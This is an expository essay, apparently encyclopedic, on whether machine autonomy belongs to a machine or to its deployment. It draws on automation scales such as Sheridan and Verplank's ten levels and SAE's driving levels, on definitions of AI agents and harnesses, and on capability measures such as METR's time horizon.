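# Machine autonomy: a property of the system or a relation among people, machines and tasks

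## What it means to call a machine autonomous

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a machine acts without human direction or help. People apply the word to robot vacuum cleaners, driverless cars, weapons, spacecraft and, more recently, software agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In robotics the usual meaning is quite narrow. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 research papers and found a stated or implied definition in 235. In 178 of these, autonomy meant how little a human operator does while the robot runs. Another 238 papers used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle".

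A machine's degree of autonomy may be a property of the machine itself, like its weight, and so stay the same from one setting to the next. Or it may be a property of a whole arrangement of people, equipment, rules and tasks that includes the machine.

### One model, three deployments

Suppose three customers run exactly the same language model.

A programmer uses an AI model as a coding assistant. The model proposes an edit or a command, and nothing happens until she approves it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, requires this approval by default. A tester runs the same model as a coding agent in a sealed test environment, which consists of a computer with no outside connection, a programming task, and a script that grades the result. Nobody intervenes for six hours, and then the tester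 wipes the machine. A small firm gives the same model its email account and a payment card, with standing instructions to answer suppliers and pay invoices, and everybody goes home for the weekend.

The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are the same in all three cases. So is whatever they encode, such as knowledge of programming languages, skill at planning, and any tendency to stop and ask when an instruction is unclear. Nearly everything else differs. The coding assistant can do little damage that the programmer hasn't first allowed. The sealed agent can make any mistake, but the effects disappear with the machine. The firm's agent can pay a fraudulent invoice on Saturday morning without anyone knowing until Monday.

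The assistant is surely the least autonomous of these. The other two are harder to rank. Neither has a person supervising it, so they rank equally on the usual robotics measure. The tester chose the sealed agent's task, its tools and when it stops, while the firm's agent has to decide for itself which emails matter. But the firm's agent depends on a mail provider, a bank and replies from suppliers, and the sealed agent needs none of these. Most people would probably call the firm's agent more autonomous, though it is hard to name a fact about the model that makes it so.

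### Agents, harnesses and deployments

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It needs other software to pay an invoice, and the names for that software are still unsettled. Even "AI agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*. They compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition concerns independence from the user and Anthropic's concerns control over the steps, so a system could satisfy one and fit the other badly.

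A working definition can stay neutral on whether autonomy is a property or a relation. A language-model agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, run in a loop by surrounding software. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) break the loop into steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes what happened, and repeats. They treat this loop as what separates an agent from a model answering a single prompt.

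The surrounding software is the harness. It gives the model its tools, memory, permissions and instructions, turns the model's text into actions, and feeds the results back. It can also contain checkpoints at which an action waits for a person's approval, which makes the harness one of the places where somebody sets how much the agent may do unasked. (Reid and colleagues reserve a second word, scaffold, for the add-ons that supply particular tools and memory. Other engineers use the two words interchangeably, and the broader sense of harness is the more convenient one.)

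A deployment is broader still. It is a model in use, with its harness, permissions, users, oversight and task. The programmer, the tester and the firm each have a different deployment of the same model.

These distinctions matter because "the system" is ambiguous. Practitioners often write agent = model + harness, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* adds that two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses differ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Someone who believes autonomy belongs to the system can therefore reply that the three-deployment example contains three systems, each with its own harness. This reply is partly right, since an approval checkpoint is a piece of software. But it doesn't account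 for whether the programmer reads what she approves, which depends on her.

### Automation, capability and agency

Automation is a machine's performance of a function that a person could otherwise perform. *Autonomy Reconsidered* (Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, 2021) illustrates the usual contrast between automation and autonomy with a toaster. A toaster on a timer automates toasting, but it heats every kind of bread for the same two minutes. A toaster that senses how brown the bread is takes over a judgement that the timer leaves to the cook. A single appliance can also switch between the two, as the paper's example of a clothes dryer shows. The dryer adjusts its heat to the moisture it senses until the owner forces it to a fixed setting.

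Capability is what a system can do under stated test conditions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish it from autonomy with a case much like the programmer's assistant. An agent that scores well on benchmarks still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A weak agent can also run unattended if the job is easy.

Researchers disagree about how agency relates to autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat the two as separate, defining agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" means little more than an impetus for action. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency because it can do little, but it has high autonomy if it works through large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback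 has more agency and less autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead treat autonomy as one component of agency, along with causal impact, the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue, and generality. Under either account, having many tools does not by itself make an agent autonomous.

Philosophers sometimes set a higher standard for autonomy. In *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Wheeler distinguishes a demanding sense from a milder one. In the demanding sense, a machine would arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. In the milder sense, people give a machine significant control within its domain. Driverless cars and invoice-paying agents raise questions about autonomy in the milder sense.

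### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Even the milder sense has two parts, and one can increase while the other decreases. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) call them self-sufficiency and self-directedness in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control while doing it.

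A household thermostat has plenty of both, so long as the task is keeping a room at a set temperature. Goodrich and colleagues put this case into mathematics. Take every course of events that a machine's program can produce within a time limit, from any starting point, and call that set BP, for behaviour potential. Some of those courses pass through the goal; call that subset SP, for success potential. The ratio of their sizes,

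fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|,

measures how far the machine can manage alone. For a thermostat that switches on an air conditioner whenever the room is too warm, with twenty minutes to bring the temperature down, the ratio is one. The thermostat never needs a person, though the range of things it does is tiny.

That result assumes an air conditioner powerful enough for the room. A weaker one will fail on some hot afternoons, and the ratio will drop below one even though the thermostat is unchanged. Goodrich and colleagues group these measures under the heading "absolute autonomy", but calculating them requires a specified environment, goal and deadline. They also simulated a robot crossing a walled grid. When the robot slipped in an unintended direction 60 per cent of the time and was allowed 40 steps, it reached the goal in none of 50 runs. It succeeded in all 50 when it slipped 10 per cent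 of the time, was allowed 60 steps and used a program that gave more weight to distant rewards. Because three things changed at once, these two results cannot isolate the effect of the environment. After testing a wider range of settings, the researchers concluded that fulfilment depends on both the program and its environment.

Self-directedness is easier to see in the case of NASA's early Mars rovers. Bradshaw and colleagues recall that the rovers' capacity to act autonomously went partly unused, because a failure would have been very expensive and the engineers did not fully trust the software. A sizeable team on Earth managed the rovers closely instead. Bradshaw and colleagues call it under-reliance when people or policies stop a machine from doing something it is competent to do. Over-trust is the reverse error, in which people give a machine more freedom than its competence warrants.

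Engineers let two of those early rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004, steer themselves on some drives. According to the *surface navigation* page of JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran them, Spirit covered 7.7 kilometres and Opportunity 45.2, with people directing some drives and the rover using its own cameras to look ahead and avoid hazards on others. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, 2007) describes how the team chose between the modes. A rover could therefore steer itself on one drive and follow a human plan on the next, with the same wheels, cameras and navigation software.

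The coding assistant resembles a rover on a directed drive. Given the same tools and programming task, it may be as self-sufficient as the sealed agent, but the approval rule keeps its self-directedness low. The firm's agent is highly self-directed, but if it cannot recognise a forged invoice, the firm has made the over-trust error.

### Three claims about where autonomy lies

Write A for how autonomous a machine is. The dispute is over what has to go in the brackets after it.

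The **system-property view** is that autonomy is a capacity a system carries from one setting to another:

A(system)

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use wording of this kind when they describe autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The philosopher Margaret Boden's account, which Wheeler sets out, is a purer example. She holds that a machine is more autonomous the more its past experience has shaped the mechanisms that drive its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arose within it rather than from a designer, and the more it can reflect on and change them. One could in principle check all three without knowing who supervises the machine. On a weaker but still useful version of the view, A can vary between settings but the ranking of machines stays the same, so an agent that is more autonomous than another in the laboratory is also more autonomous in the office.

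Fewer people treat autonomy purely as a property of the system than their wording suggests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the profile of a single underlying model may vary hugely with its environment and tools. They classify most of that variation as a difference in causal impact, which lets them keep autonomy as a separate capacity. But the levels of their autonomy scale refer to the principal, the person or group on whose behalf the agent acts. For example, at "partial autonomy" the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take over, so it is difficult to place a machine at that level without knowing something about the people around it.

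The **dependence claim** is the weaker of two relational claims. How autonomous a machine is varies with its task, setting and supervision:

A(system, people, infrastructure, task)

On the relational view, a machine's autonomy can change when the people or the task change, even if the machine stays the same. This is almost trivial, and the view is useful only if such changes are common and large. Anthropic adopts a version of it in a study of its agents in use, where it calls autonomy an emergent characteristic of a deployment. It lists the model's behaviour among the things that shape autonomy, along with how the user oversees the model and how the product is designed.

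The dependence claim is compatible with real capacities in the machine. A car's stopping distance depends on the road, the tyres and the driver, but the brakes still have a real capacity to slow the car. In the notation, holding the system fixed while the other three terms vary gives a profile of how much direction and help the system needs in each setting. Two machines with different profiles are themselves different. Someone attracted to the system-property view can therefore accept dependence, give up the single number, and treat the profile as the machine's property. This position may resolve much of the apparent disagreement between engineers on the two sides.

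The **constitutive claim** goes further: apart from an arrangement, there is no fact about how autonomous a machine is. A(system) is then undefined, just as "tenant" is undefined for a person considered apart from any landlord or lease. Under this claim, a model still has its weights, its speed and its error rate on a given test, but none of these amounts to autonomy.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a definition of this form, calling an agent autonomous when no principal retains authority over its behaviour. Owning the agent or being able to switch it off is not enough to count as authority. On this definition none of the three deployments is autonomous, because the programmer, the tester and the firm each keep authority over what the model does, even over a weekend when nobody uses it. If the firm gave up that authority and left the agent running, the agent would become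 autonomous without any change to its software. The paper treats operational self-sufficiency as a separate property of behaviour, which an agent can have with or without a principal. That seems the right way to make a claim about what autonomy is without denying that some machines cope alone better than others.

Evidence of dependence does not establish the constitutive claim. Measuring a car's stopping distance requires a road, for example, but the car's brakes are still real. Defending the constitutive claim takes a further argument, such as that the arrangement itself produces the boundary between the machine and its surroundings. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman makes a similar argument. The position of Bradshaw and colleagues is harder to classify. They describe autonomy as an idealised characterisation of interactions between machine, work and situation, which sounds constitutive, but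 most of their engineering advice requires only dependence.

### Two tests

The views can be tested by moving the same model between deployments like the programmer's and the firm's, and then by swapping models within one deployment. If autonomy belongs to the system, errors, interventions and harmful actions should depend mostly on the model, or models should at least rank the same across deployments. If the dependence claim is true in its interesting form, a good share of the variation should depend on the people, the infrastructure and the task. The same comparison works for pilots with autopilots and for cars with remote staff. But even if deployment explained nearly all the variation, that result would fit both the dependence claim and the constitutive one.

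The other test is which view gives a more practical basis for rules. A rule has to apply to something that an authority can identify, examine and hold somebody responsible for. A model is convenient because one developer makes it and can test it before release. But a rule based only on the model would treat the programmer's assistant and the firm's weekend agent alike. A rule for deployments could treat them differently, though the authority would have to find out what a very large number of firms have connected to their email and bank accounts, and notice when one of them changes a setting.

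## Scales of automation, from Sheridan and Verplank to the SAE driving levels

Engineers have ranked machines by how much they do without people since at least the 1970s. Many later scales descend from a list of ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew up in 1978. SAE International, an engineering standards body, maintains the best-known scale today, which has six levels and covers driving. The levels on these scales are defined mostly by which jobs fall to the machine and which to a person. Numbering them still seems to favour the view that autonomy is a property of the system, because "this is a Level 4 car" sounds like a statement about the car.

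### Ten levels for undersea work

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share the work of searching the sea floor, recovering objects and handling equipment there. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Divers were already working near the limits of safe depth. Remote vehicles could go deeper, but their arms were clumsier than human hands, and cloudy water and delayed signals made the vehicles harder to control. Many undersea jobs also varied too much from one time to the next for a fixed routine, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do them alone.

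Sheridan's laboratory worked on a compromise called supervisory control. A computer senses and acts on its own for short periods, under restricted conditions, while a person watches, gives it new instructions and sometimes takes over. One of the laboratory's experimental systems could take a nut off a bolt this way. The operator guided its arm to the nut and pressed a button. The computer gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on its thread, so the computer let go, went back and turned again. When the nut came free, the arm put it in a box and the computer returned control to the operator. The operator could also take control at any point by pulling on a stick.

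The ten levels are ways of dividing a single decision in work of this kind. In paraphrase:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out an action that the person hands over | Finds the options, chooses one and starts it |
| 2 | Helps to find the options | Chooses and starts the action |
| 3 | Helps to find the options and suggests one | Chooses, and may ignore the suggestion |
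| 4 | Chooses an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Chooses an action and carries it out if the person agrees | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Chooses an action, announces it and goes ahead | Has time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports | Learns afterwards what happened |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | Can ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it judges that the person should know | Learns what the computer passes on |
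| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, does it, and decides whether to report | Learns what the computer passes on |

Each row specifies who proposes, chooses, approves and reports. The last few rows show that this division can have little to do with the machine's skill. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the computer does the same job, and only the reporting differs. The programmer's coding assistant, which waits for approval before each edit, is at level 5. The small firm's invoice-paying agent is at level 7 if it must report every payment, and at level 8 if it keeps a record that the owner can ask to see. The firm could move the agent between these two levels by changing a notification setting, without affecting how well it pays invoices.

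A single scale of ten levels also combines things that can vary separately. A machine that needs permission for every action but never reports the results would be at level 5 for permission and near level 9 for reporting. The levels describe a single decision, so they can't be used to rank a whole job made up of many. In the nut example, the operator decides where the arm should start, and the computer decides whether the nut is free.

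### Four stages and a profile

The ten levels mostly cover choosing and acting. They cover little of the work that comes before a choice, such as noticing that something is wrong and working out what it means. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model that includes this earlier work. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from entirely manual to entirely automatic, so a system is described by four levels instead of the older scale's one.

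Suppose a patient in intensive care needs an insulin drip to keep her blood sugar in a safe range. A sensor under her skin takes a reading every few minutes and a screen highlights any that are too high or too low, so automation of information gathering is high. Software uses the readings and recent doses to predict her blood sugar over the next hour, but the nurse has to judge whether the prediction makes sense given what else is wrong with the patient, so automation of the analysis is medium. The software then suggests a new drip rate, which the nurse is free to ignore (level 3 on the older scale), so automation of the choice is low. Once the nurse enters a rate, the pump adjusts the flow by itself, so automation of the action is high.

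| Stage | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Acquiring information | | | | ● |
| Analysing it | | | ● | |
| Selecting an action | | ● | | |
| Carrying it out | | | | ● |

If none, low, medium and high are 0, 1, 2 and 3, this arrangement has the profile

P = (3, 2, 1, 3).

A second hospital uses the same equipment but lets the software set the rate unless the nurse objects within two minutes. Its profile is Q = (3, 2, 3, 3). A third hospital has no sensor. A nurse draws blood every hour and types in the result, and the software then sets the rate as in the second hospital. Its profile is R = (0, 2, 3, 3).

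One profile is clearly more automated than another if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. By that rule, Q is more automated than both P and R. But P and R can't be ranked against each other, because P is higher at acquiring information and R is higher at selecting an action. Adding up the four numbers wouldn't help, because they are ranks, and nobody has established how much a step in measuring blood counts for against a step in choosing a dose. Researchers who compare experiments by degree of automation, which combines the level with how late in the chain it comes, therefore have to use only pairs of systems with a clear ranking.

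It isn't obvious that such a profile belongs to the equipment, as the system-property view requires. The first two hospitals have the same sensor, software and pump, but their profiles differ because they gave the nurse different powers. A tired nurse who accepts every suggestion without looking also leaves the choice to the software in practice, although selection would still be "low" under the hospital's written procedure.

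### The six driving levels

SAE International first published its driving levels in January 2014, in a document usually called J3016. It produced the April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. Most of the levels came from a scheme that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published in 2013. SAE's main addition was Level 5, for a system that can drive wherever a person can.

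The definitions use a few technical terms. The *dynamic driving task* is what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave. *Fallback* is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. A person or a system must then either keep driving or bring the car to a stable stop, which the standard calls a *minimal risk condition*. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed a feature to work. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

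| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person, when alerted | Limited | "Fallback-ready user" |
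| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

The biggest change is between Levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over the whole dynamic driving task. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the system needs a person as a fallback. If a Level 3 feature driving in a motorway traffic jam reaches a crash scene it cannot get around, it alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then takes the wheel. If a Level 4 car develops a fault in a city centre, it switches on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for help. Some Level 3 features can also pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder, but they are still Level 3 because they would need the person on a bridge without a shoulder.

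SAE International does not rate automatic emergency braking above Level 0, however advanced its sensors, because a momentary intervention doesn't change the driver's role. Ordinary cruise control also stays at Level 0 because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic.

### What an SAE level is a level of

The SAE levels apply to whichever driving feature is engaged, although people in the industry often speak of "a Level 4 vehicle". The same car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4, all using much of the same hardware and software. With every feature switched off, it is at Level 0. SAE International therefore advises against the phrases "automated vehicle" and "autonomous vehicle". It accepts that a level effectively describes the vehicle as well as the feature only when the vehicle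 is meant to be driven solely by an automated system.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. According to the standard, no practical set of tests could conclusively establish the level. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving remains the fallback-ready user, because the design gives them that role. Similarly, a Level 5 feature doesn't drop to Level 4 because it meets one road it can't handle. A prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 is at Level 4 during road tests, even if a test driver has to supervise it throughout.

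Although a feature's level depends on design intent, a manufacturer cannot choose the level freely. A feature that sometimes relies on a remote person to take over the driving, for example, is at Level 3, not Level 4. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, illustrates the difference in a published interview, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A double-parked vehicle blocks a driverless car's lane, and the car would have to cross a double yellow line to get past. The car's level depends on what the design has an employee in a control room do. If the employee steers the car round with a joystick, that is remote driving and the car is at Level 3. If the employee sends instructions and the car makes the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance and the car is at Level 4.

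The standard also calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names and imply no ranking by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. For example, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

These levels are ordered by how much of the driving the system takes over from a person, so "nominal" is still a strange word for them. Each level from 1 to 4 adds to what the system does at the level below, and Level 5 removes the limits on where the system can do it. The standard itself mentions a "step-wise progression through the levels" when it describes how SAE adapted the German scheme. SAE can defensibly claim only that this order does not rank the levels by quality or difficulty.

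SAE's reasons for rejecting the word "autonomous" are the most useful for the dispute about where autonomy lies. According to the standard, robotics and AI researchers long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. This pairing of ability and authority is close to Bradshaw and colleagues' distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness. In popular use, the word then broadened to mean much the same as "automated". Some people now apply it only to Level 5 and others to every level, while some American state laws use it for roughly Level 3 and above.

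The broadened use of "autonomous" also obscures whether a vehicle depends on anything outside itself. In its standard, SAE International says that a system should count as "cooperative rather than autonomous" if it relies on communication or cooperation with outside entities for important functions, such as collecting data. SAE also notes that autonomy in law means self-governance, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

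### What the scales are good for

The best argument for levels is that they make handovers clear. A person in the driver's seat needs to know whether to watch the road, and the only useful answers are yes and no. In the SAE International interview, Wendling insists that there is no such thing as the "Level 2-Plus" that suppliers had begun to advertise. If a car occasionally gets something wrong, so that the driver has to keep paying attention, it is not performing the whole driving task. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but it is Level 2 because it cannot guarantee a warning every time something goes wrong. Its drivers have to keep their eyes on the road, and a camera checks that they do.

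At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must respond when the car signals them to take over. The car must deal with urgent dangers itself, because it makes no sense to hand over the wheel in the middle of an emergency. Wendling says that Germany has put this requirement into law. A passenger at Level 4 does not have to respond and can go to sleep. The people inside could not learn any of this from a description of the car's sensors and software, however detailed.

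Levels also help researchers compare automation consistently across studies. An experimenter can keep the task and the software the same and compare people who must approve each action (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) with people who can only veto it (level 6). Another laboratory can then repeat the comparison in a cockpit or a control room. Without such a scale, "more automation" might mean better sensors in one study and less supervision in another.

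J3016 also provides a convenient common vocabulary. Wendling calls it a convention that "could be other than it is", and says its critics couldn't make their arguments without the language it supplied. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case. It argues that the standard began by fixing technical terms, later took in the roles of people, and then grew to cover fleet operations and remote assistance centres. SAE published the report, so it is not a neutral source, but the definitions in the 2021 edition of J3016 do cover all of these.

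Evidence from outside SAE is more mixed. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examines how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels. Drivers learn about them from the media and consider them when buying cars, while manufacturers and policymakers use them to communicate inside and outside their organisations. The specialised terms make communication more efficient, but the standard is less clear to these groups than SAE intends, and its topics do not match what they need to know. The study also concludes that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose.

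### The levels as a roadmap

Two social researchers who spent three years studying and interviewing the developers of self-driving cars have made a deeper objection. They accept that the levels gave engineers a much-needed language, but argue that once the levels reached newspapers, investors and governments, people began to read them as stages of progress. Numbering the levels from 0 to 5 suggests that automation grows in a straight line, that each step replaces some human work, and that development ends when no human work is left. Level 5 then seems the obvious goal, although the chief executive of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, said in 2018 that he was not sure anyone would ever reach it. The numbering also makes Level 3 look easier than Level 4. It may well be harder, because it relies on a person to take over in an emergency after they have stopped paying attention.

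The researchers also argue that the level numbers leave out how much a system depends on its surroundings. When they wrote, Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the small, low-speed shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport were both "Level 4", but had little else in common. The Heathrow shuttles are more like driverless trains than cars. London's Victoria line has run automatically since 1968 and the Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers on board since 1987, both with fairly simple technology, because the railway keeps nearly everything unexpected off the track. The researchers argue that driverless cars also depend heavily on maps, road markings, data connections, traffic rules and the habits of pedestrians. The SAE levels put all of this under the operational design domain and give it no further structure. Public debate therefore concentrates on sensors and computing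 power, and neglects who would have to adapt the streets and who would pay. The researchers would prefer descriptions of the conditions each system needs, including a grading of roads by the support they offer.

The US Defense Science Board had already complained in 2012 that readers mistook levels of autonomy for steps of increasing difficulty.

SAE answers the charge that its levels work as a roadmap with the passage about nominal levels and Wendling's remark that J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public". She adds that marketing people will play games with names and that technical people know the difference. This answer is fairly weak, because SAE lists usefulness in law, media and public discourse among the standard's guiding principles and has issued a simplified chart of the levels for laypeople. Wendling concedes that the chart's designers never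 found a correct way to show who watches and responds to the road, which is what separates Level 2 from Level 3. Since SAE numbers the levels from 0 to 5 on a public chart, it can expect people to read them as a ranking, even though the standard calls them nominal.

The SAE standard accounts for the surroundings better. It acknowledges that the division of roles and the conditions of use are independent of each other, and that the levels combine them into one list "for simplicity". An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has to give both the level and the operational design domain, so calling a feature "Level 4" without giving its domain misuses the standard. Described accurately, the Arizona minivans and the Heathrow shuttles would share a level but have very different descriptions.

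That reply addresses only part of the objection. An operational design domain might require clear lane markings, but it wouldn't specify which public authority has to repaint them or whether pedestrians will have to change where they cross. An engineering document can reasonably omit these details, but they matter a good deal to a city deciding whether to allow the cars.

The two sides disagree most directly about prototypes. The researchers hold that a car that needs a backup driver for safety is at Level 3 at most, regardless of what its maker plans to sell. SAE's rule puts the same car at Level 4 if the production design is Level 4. The SAE rule makes sense for comparing products, since otherwise every new feature would change level on the day its maker removed the test driver. But the assigned level doesn't show whether a prototype currently needs an alert person, which is what matters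 to somebody crossing the road in front of it.

### How far the scales treat autonomy as intrinsic

None of these scales gives a value for A(system), a machine's autonomy considered apart from everything else. SAE International says that what is central to its taxonomy is the roles of the user and the driving system "in relation to each other". In the notation used for the three claims, an SAE level together with its operational design domain is closer to

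D(feature, intended role of the person, intended conditions),

where D stands for a description of how the design divides the driving. The people and the surroundings are both inside the brackets, as the dependence claim would have them. They are there as the manufacturer intends them to be, however. The level stays the same when a real driver falls asleep or a real road floods. It therefore travels with the feature from one owner to the next, much as a weight or an engine size would, and this probably explains why people so easily take it for a property of the car.

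In one case, the standard bases the level on what the machine can do rather than on the arrangement. A system that can drive on every road in the United States could still be Level 5 if the law or a lack of customers kept it out of Canada and Mexico, because the limit doesn't come from the technology. But this is only a capacity to drive. By SAE's own definitions, a car could have it and still not be autonomous if it relied on outside help for important functions.

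The scales are therefore weak evidence for the view that autonomy is a property of the system. They classify automation, the division of work between machine and person, and a Level 4 car may be autonomous or cooperative in SAE's sense without changing level. But they don't refute the view either, because dividing a task sensibly requires some idea of what the machine can do reliably. A manufacturer that assigns Level 4 relies on its knowledge of how the feature performed in development and testing.

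## The case that autonomy belongs to the system

Defenders of the system-property view argue that autonomy means what a machine can do by itself, and that this is a fact about the machine no matter who supervises it. The strictest version of their case comes from computer scientists who tried to define a software agent in the 1990s. Testers of language models now rely on a looser version.

### Goals of its own

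Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe (2003), in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, complain that their colleagues mostly assume autonomy instead of defining it. People call a program autonomous when they see it get around obstacles without direction, but they can't say what inside the program makes it autonomous.

Some researchers had tried to be more exact by measuring an agent's independence. In 1999, Barber and Martin based their measure on who makes a decision. An agent that decides alone is completely autonomous, one that decides jointly has less autonomy the more partners it has, and one that only takes orders has none. In 2001, Brainov and Hexmoor distinguished autonomy from the user, from the group and from the environment. These definitions are relative because they describe an agent's autonomy *from* something. Cristiano Castelfranchi also analyses autonomy as a relation between an agent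 and whoever it might depend on, but he recognises motivational autonomy too, which concerns where the agent's goals come from.

Luck and colleagues define an agent as autonomous if and only if it generates its own goals. They use a formal framework from Luck and d'Inverno (1995), *Agency and Autonomy*, in which an object is anything with abilities, an agent is an object with at least one goal, and an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation. The goal can be someone else's, so a knife that somebody is using to cut a steak counts as that person's agent. A riveting robot in an aircraft factory is also an agent, but it would be autonomous only if it had a motivation such as hunger or a need to achieve.

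Goals come from motivations. Greed, for example, does not specify a state of affairs to bring about, but it can lead to the goal of robbing a bank. Suppose a delivery robot has a "hunger" that grows as its battery drains. Once the hunger passes a threshold, the robot searches its store of known goals for the one that would reduce the hunger most. It then adopts the goal of reaching a charger, without anyone assigning it that goal at the time. Motivations also prevent an infinite regress, in which every agent takes its goals from another agent and no goal has an origin.

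The relative definitions don't distinguish depending on others from serving them. Someone who can't finish a paper alone and asks a colleague for help becomes more dependent, and by Barber and Martin's measure she loses autonomy if they then share the decisions. But the paper is still her project, she chose to ask, and unlike a knife, the colleague can refuse. The definitions make the opposite error with a household thermostat, which hardly depends on anybody but has no goal except the one its owner set. Wheeler borrows a related point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A footballer can use the wind, which she doesn't control, to score from a free kick without having any less control over the kick.

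Luck and colleagues expressly allow an autonomous agent to depend on others, and even to submit to another's authority when that serves the agent's interests. So Bradshaw and colleagues can't be quite right to read the absolute definition as a belief in autonomy as self-sufficiency.

Applied to language models, though, the definition doesn't distinguish the small firm's weekend agent from the programmer's assistant. The weekend agent chooses which email to open first, but only to carry out the firm's instructions. If such choices don't count as goals of its own, neither system is autonomous. If training has given the model something like motivations, such as a pull towards finishing tasks, both are autonomous, and equally so. This follows from the system-property view, since both deployments use the same model, but it doesn't help somebody decide which of the two needs watching. Luck and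 colleagues set aside the possibility that goal generation comes in degrees, and they accept independence as a practical stand-in for autonomy because people can measure it.

### A glass in its packing

A more useful version of the view drops the requirement about goals and treats autonomy as a disposition, a fact about what something would do in conditions that may never arise. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, because the foam keeps it from breaking without making it any tougher. Similarly, a system may be able to act unaided even if nobody ever lets it. The early Mars rovers could do more alone than their engineers allowed, and a coding assistant that waits for approval before every edit could make those edits without it.

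The argument matters in practice because a model's weights are a file. Anyone who copies the file gets the model's abilities without the programmer who used to read each command before approving it. The approval step is also often just a setting. If the programmer turned it off and left the model unattended, GPT-2, a model from 2019, would produce broken text and complete nothing, whereas a current model might finish the day's work. The change to the setting is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

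Weights do nothing without a harness and a good deal of hardware, but the harness can be very simple. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8 per cent of the software problems in a benchmark with a harness of roughly 100 lines of code, and 77.6 per cent with a far more elaborate one. If so little code is enough, most of the ability is presumably in the weights.

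The argument works better for self-sufficiency than for self-directedness, because being able to manage without supervision is different from being free of it. A prisoner who can walk is still not free to leave. Some of what affects self-directedness, such as a tendency to stop and ask, stays with a model's weights when it is moved, but permission does not. Anyone who thinks permission is part of autonomy will therefore say that the example of the packed glass shows only that capability is intrinsic.

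### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measurement of what models can do unaided, the *time horizon*, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced there. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

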